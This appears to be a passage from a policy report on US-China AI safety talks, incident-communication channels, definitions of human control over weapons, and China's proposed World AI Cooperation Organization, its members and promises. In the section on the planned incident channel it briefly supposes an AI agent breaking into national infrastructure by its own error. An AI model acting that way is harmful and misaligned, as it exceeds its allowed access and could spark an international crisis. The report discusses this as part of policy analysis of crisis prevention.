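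China seeks status and access as well as safety. Guo described the dialogue in September as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). With this phrase, China is asking the United States to treat it as an equal, and Chinese officials regard the chip controls as a refusal to do so. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua's CISS, suggested in May that the governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. He wanted the AI talks to cover social effects such as youth unemployment, which Chinese documents also treat as part of *anquan*.

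Beijing has followed that advice to some extent. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented computing power abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries protested, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still received Trump warmly. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China needs Trump's goodwill to stop further controls. In July 2024, by contrast, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Its restraint in 2026 may reflect a greater concern about AI risk, but Garcia Herrero's explanation is simpler and also explains Xi's warmth.

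China has continued to protest US export curbs outside the safety talks. On 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The report also says the latest restrictions have slowed the development of some Chinese models, which gives Beijing a growing reason to raise chips again.

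Bilateral talks also fit awkwardly with China's idea of inclusiveness. When a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough for global AI governance, Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel. Trump's "the two of us" suggests a very different arrangement. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, reconciles bilateral cooperation with inclusiveness in Tsinghua University's *Beyond the AI race* (2026). She contrasts seeing AI as a strategic asset with seeing it as a global public good, and attributes the second view to China. She argues that the two leading powers "share a responsibility to cooperate" on safety standards, crisis communication and risk evaluation.

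That is reasonable for dangers that only these two countries' labs can create, but less satisfactory for other countries that suffer the consequences. One of the best-known incidents so far involved OpenAI's agents and an Australian government data portal, and Australia would not be part of the planned channel between Beijing and Washington.

### Unofficial talks and shared definitions

Scholars and former officials from the two countries had been discussing these questions for years before their governments did. Such meetings, often called Track II, are not binding, so participants can explore ideas that a serving official could not raise. A series of talks between Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution began in 2019 under Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, and reached its 14th round by August 2026. It has concentrated on national security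 and military AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, whose joint statements have gone further than either government on loss of control.

The two sides in the security talks began by defining their terms because *anquan* is much broader than "security", and they could not assume they were discussing the same thing. When Chinese and American experts exchanged definitions in Munich in 2025, each side wrote its own. Writing separate definitions avoids a long negotiation over a common text and lets officials on both sides see where a familiar word may mislead them.

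The planned incident channel has the same problem. In September, Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of event would justify using it or what each government would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The answers would matter most in a case described by Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, in which an AI agent breaks into American or Chinese infrastructure by its own error and its country has to convince the other that it did not order an attack.

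*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, recommends that the Chinese and American governments form a habit of talking before an AI crisis occurs. Unofficial talks can help build that habit, though there is little public evidence that they caused any particular agreement. The subjects that reached the official agenda, such as human control of weapons, were obvious enough that governments might have chosen them anyway.

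"Human control" also needs a definition. The 2024 understanding was about human control over a decision, while Bessent spoke in 2026 of a human being "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is involved but may have little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The Tsinghua and Brookings participants could work through such scenarios before their governments agree on a name for the technology.

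## What does the World AI Cooperation Organization offer, and who has joined?

China has proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, for countries left out of an arrangement between Washington and Beijing. It offers members help with AI, a way to find partners and suppliers, and a seat on a council, and it requires very little of them. By November 2026, 38 countries had signed its founding agreement, but the organization had not started work.

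### From proposal to signing

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that, according to Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and any willing government could join. President Xi Jinping raised the idea again at the APEC summit in South Korea that November, and Vladimir Putin endorsed it in talks with Xi in February 2026 (Interfax, 2026). In June 2026, Chinese officials said they were speeding up preparations (CGTN, 2026).

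Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that before the signing ceremony on 16 July, no country had formally announced that it would join. Some had prepared less conspicuously. Mail.ru's news service (2026) reported that Kazakhstan's government put the agreement online for public comment until 15 July and signed it the next day. Late objections therefore had no realistic chance of changing the text.

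Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The statement was useful to Beijing, although the UN did not sign the agreement.

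Eight more countries signed within about two weeks. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members but did not name the newest one.

### The founding agreement

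WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council can also set up working groups and admit other states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. SESEC compares WAICO with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which is based on the OECD's AI principles, and describes WAICO as a counterpart oriented toward developing countries.

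Both inclusiveness and safety appear in the agreement. They have very different places in the work that China plans.

| | Inclusiveness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Respect for sovereignty and the diversity of civilizations; membership open to any state | A people-centred approach |
| Aims | Closing the digital and AI divides; a non-discriminatory environment for AI development | Reducing risks; "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI |
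| Functions | Support for open source | Common technical standards, which could include safety standards |
| First work priorities | Capacity building; matching supply with demand; support for the UN | None |

The principles and aims come from SESEC's account, and the three priorities come from CCTV News (2026). The functions come from *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states.

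The organization's first priority is capacity building, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The second is to connect countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to help members spread AI through their economies, as China's "AI+" plan does. The third is to support the UN and carry out its Global Digital Compact. In 2025 Ma said that guidelines would come first. A year later the emphasis had moved to access and trade, even though Xi demanded at a conference that same week that AI always remain under human control.

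CCTV also reported an assurance that membership would not affect countries' cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. That makes joining easy, but it also makes WAICO an unlikely place for strict safety rules. Before requiring a developer to hold back a dangerous model, for example, members would first have to agree that the constraint was necessary. Kazakhstan's summary gives safety somewhat more weight, since it mentions common approaches to governance, standards and safe development. It also says the organization is limited to civilian purposes, so autonomous weapons would stay in the separate UN talks.

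CCTV says the agreement covers decision-making procedures, but neither its report nor SESEC's describes how the Council votes, who pays for the organization, or how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The smaller members' influence will depend on these details. If each member had one vote, the smaller members could outvote China. If votes were weighted by contributions, China would probably have the most, and Chinese scholars criticize the International Monetary Fund for this arrangement. If every decision required consensus, China could block any decision, as could a small member such as Lesotho.

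### Where the organization stands in December 2026

Xi announced WAICO's establishment on 17 July, but signing the agreement usually shows only that a government intends to join. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to make the organization operational (Yicai, 2026).

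Russia followed in November. Its government accepted the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China, Tatar-inform (2026) reported. As depositary, China keeps the official text and receives such notices. The Russian business site Klerk (2026) gives 26 November both as the date the agreement takes effect and as the date of the Russian government's resolution. It is more likely the date of the resolution, because Guo's remarks two weeks earlier suggested that other countries had yet to ratify. According to SESEC, the members were also still settling the leadership.

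### The members

SESEC lists 37 of the 38 signatories. Those with an asterisk signed after the ceremony.

| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Brunei\*, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran\*, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam\* |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan\*, Tanzania\*, Togo\*, Zambia |
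| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica\*, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia\*, Serbia |

Most signatories are middle-income countries, but they range from oil-rich Brunei and Oman to Mozambique and Sudan. Eleven were on the UN's list of 44 least developed countries when they signed, so three-quarters of the countries with the strongest claim to help with AI had not joined.

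SESEC cites a Chinese scientific exchange centre's estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. By ordinary population figures, they have about 40% of the world's people, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. Most of the members' territory belongs to Russia, China and Brazil.

SESEC's list does not include the United States, Canada, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia or any EU country. It also lacks several large developing countries, including India, Nigeria, Mexico, Egypt, Bangladesh and the Philippines. India, Mexico and the Philippines had declined to sponsor China's UN resolution on AI capacity building in 2024. The prime ministers of Thailand and Cambodia both spoke at the Shanghai conference, but only Cambodia signed.

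Many members belong to groups in which China already has influence. Seven of the ten BRICS countries have signed, all but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and so have seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. But some signatories also take part in other international AI efforts. Georgia was among the first countries to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia take part in GPAI, and Indonesia and Kenya endorsed the ministers' statement at the Seoul safety summit, which China did not endorse.

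### What China has promised and what it has delivered

WAICO has no known budget, so for now its members depend on what China offers separately. China has made three sets of promises: the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan of September 2024, Xi's pledges of July 2026, and the planning ministry's cooperation plan of the same month.

Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year. If China spread them evenly over some 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than eight a year. That could make a real difference to a small regulator with nobody who understands AI, but it would not give a country enough engineers to build its own systems. The AI weather-warning system he promised to 30 countries is more tangible, and its success would be easy to check by whether they receive usable warnings before storms.

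The documented results so far are mostly meetings, such as the seminars held by China's Group of Friends at the UN. At a forum during the Shanghai conference, Fudan University's vice president, Chen Zhimin, announced a programme for visiting scholars from the Global South, according to the university. Fudan also released an index of AI governance from the Global South's perspective.

When Guo described WAICO's progress in November, he cited the number of members and China's ratification, and promised "practical cooperation" with the Global South. He did not mention any training course, centre or warning system that had opened. Five months is too short to judge five-year pledges. The 2024 plan has had more time, but attendance at its seminars is still easier to document than any lasting gain in what the participants' countries can do.

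Chinese scholars have proposed a more demanding standard, "capacity co-building", in which a country learns to run and regulate AI itself. To show that it has met this standard, China would have to report how many former trainees now work as regulators or engineers, and how many projects local staff keep running after the Chinese experts leave. Counts of training places and signatories don't show whether a country can do this work itself.

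### Do developing countries accept the idea?

In May 2026 Arindrajit Basu, who studies China's AI diplomacy, judged that support for China's plans was lacking. Two months later Beijing persuaded dozens of governments to sign a treaty, which weakened that judgement. The signatories include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which have influence of their own and do not simply follow China.

The signing is consistent with Basu's broader finding that developing countries take what is useful from China without endorsing its wider programme. Support for China's proposals falls as the commitment involved grows, even when that commitment is light. More than 140 countries sponsored China's UN resolution on capacity building, and the Group of Friends has 80 members, including some UN bodies, but only 38 have signed the WAICO agreement. The conference that opened the day after the signing ceremony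 drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of those represented did not join.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China has also questioned the breadth of the membership. The eight later signatures only partly resolve her doubts. Vietnam is an important addition, but Iran and Sudan are under heavy Western sanctions and had few alternatives. In a 2026 study, Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang also describe the Global South as divided.

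The members' own explanations are mostly practical. Kazakhstan's government wanted access to a forum for sharing good practice and a way to narrow its technological gap. Russia's Deputy Prime Minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Interfax that his country was one of the few with its own large language models, and that membership would help promote Russian products in foreign markets. Both governments could want these things without sharing China's views on sovereignty or civilizations. An Asian diplomat was similarly detached, telling Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" (quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*).

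WAICO is also in tension with China's demand that the UN be the main channel for AI governance, because China chose to build it outside the UN, where its hosts would not have to negotiate every clause with the United States or India. Chinese officials reply that it will support the UN, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes it as an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. European governments also worked outside the UN when they wrote their AI convention in the Council of Europe.

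### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

SESEC finds that most WAICO members have limited technological capabilities. It compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and construction abroad, and asks whether WAICO's open structure will bring real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice.

Members could come to depend on Chinese suppliers without any pressure from Beijing. WAICO might match a health ministry that wants a diagnostic system with a company that can build one. The company will often be Chinese, because few other members have much to sell. The ministry's data formats, staff training and maintenance contracts are then designed around that company's products. If members later agree on common technical standards, they have good reason to choose the ones their systems already meet. Each decision is sensible, but together they make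 it expensive to change supplier.

Chinese officials and scholars have several replies. CCTV reported that members remain free to work with anyone else, and China's ambassador in Geneva defines digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without taking sides. Users can keep a copy of an open model, which nobody can take back. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin of Fudan add that a country can control technology it does not own. Officials can point out that the alternative is often dependence on American companies, and that in November the US government restricted chip exports to three WAICO members, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia.

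The comparison with the United States is fair, and a country with two possible suppliers can bargain better than a country with one. But the formal freedom to choose does not remove the difficulty of switching, which the Fudan scholars themselves describe in writing about Western platforms. Users of a downloaded model will also want the next version as theirs becomes outdated.

China has proposed limits on AI exports, and its commerce ministry has promised easier exports for cooperation among WAICO members. This would benefit poorer members. It would also let Beijing favour members over non-members, even though China's 2023 Initiative opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. Any state may join WAICO, which makes it less exclusive than the G7, but a government that stayed out to keep its distance from both China and the United States could find Chinese technology harder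 to obtain.
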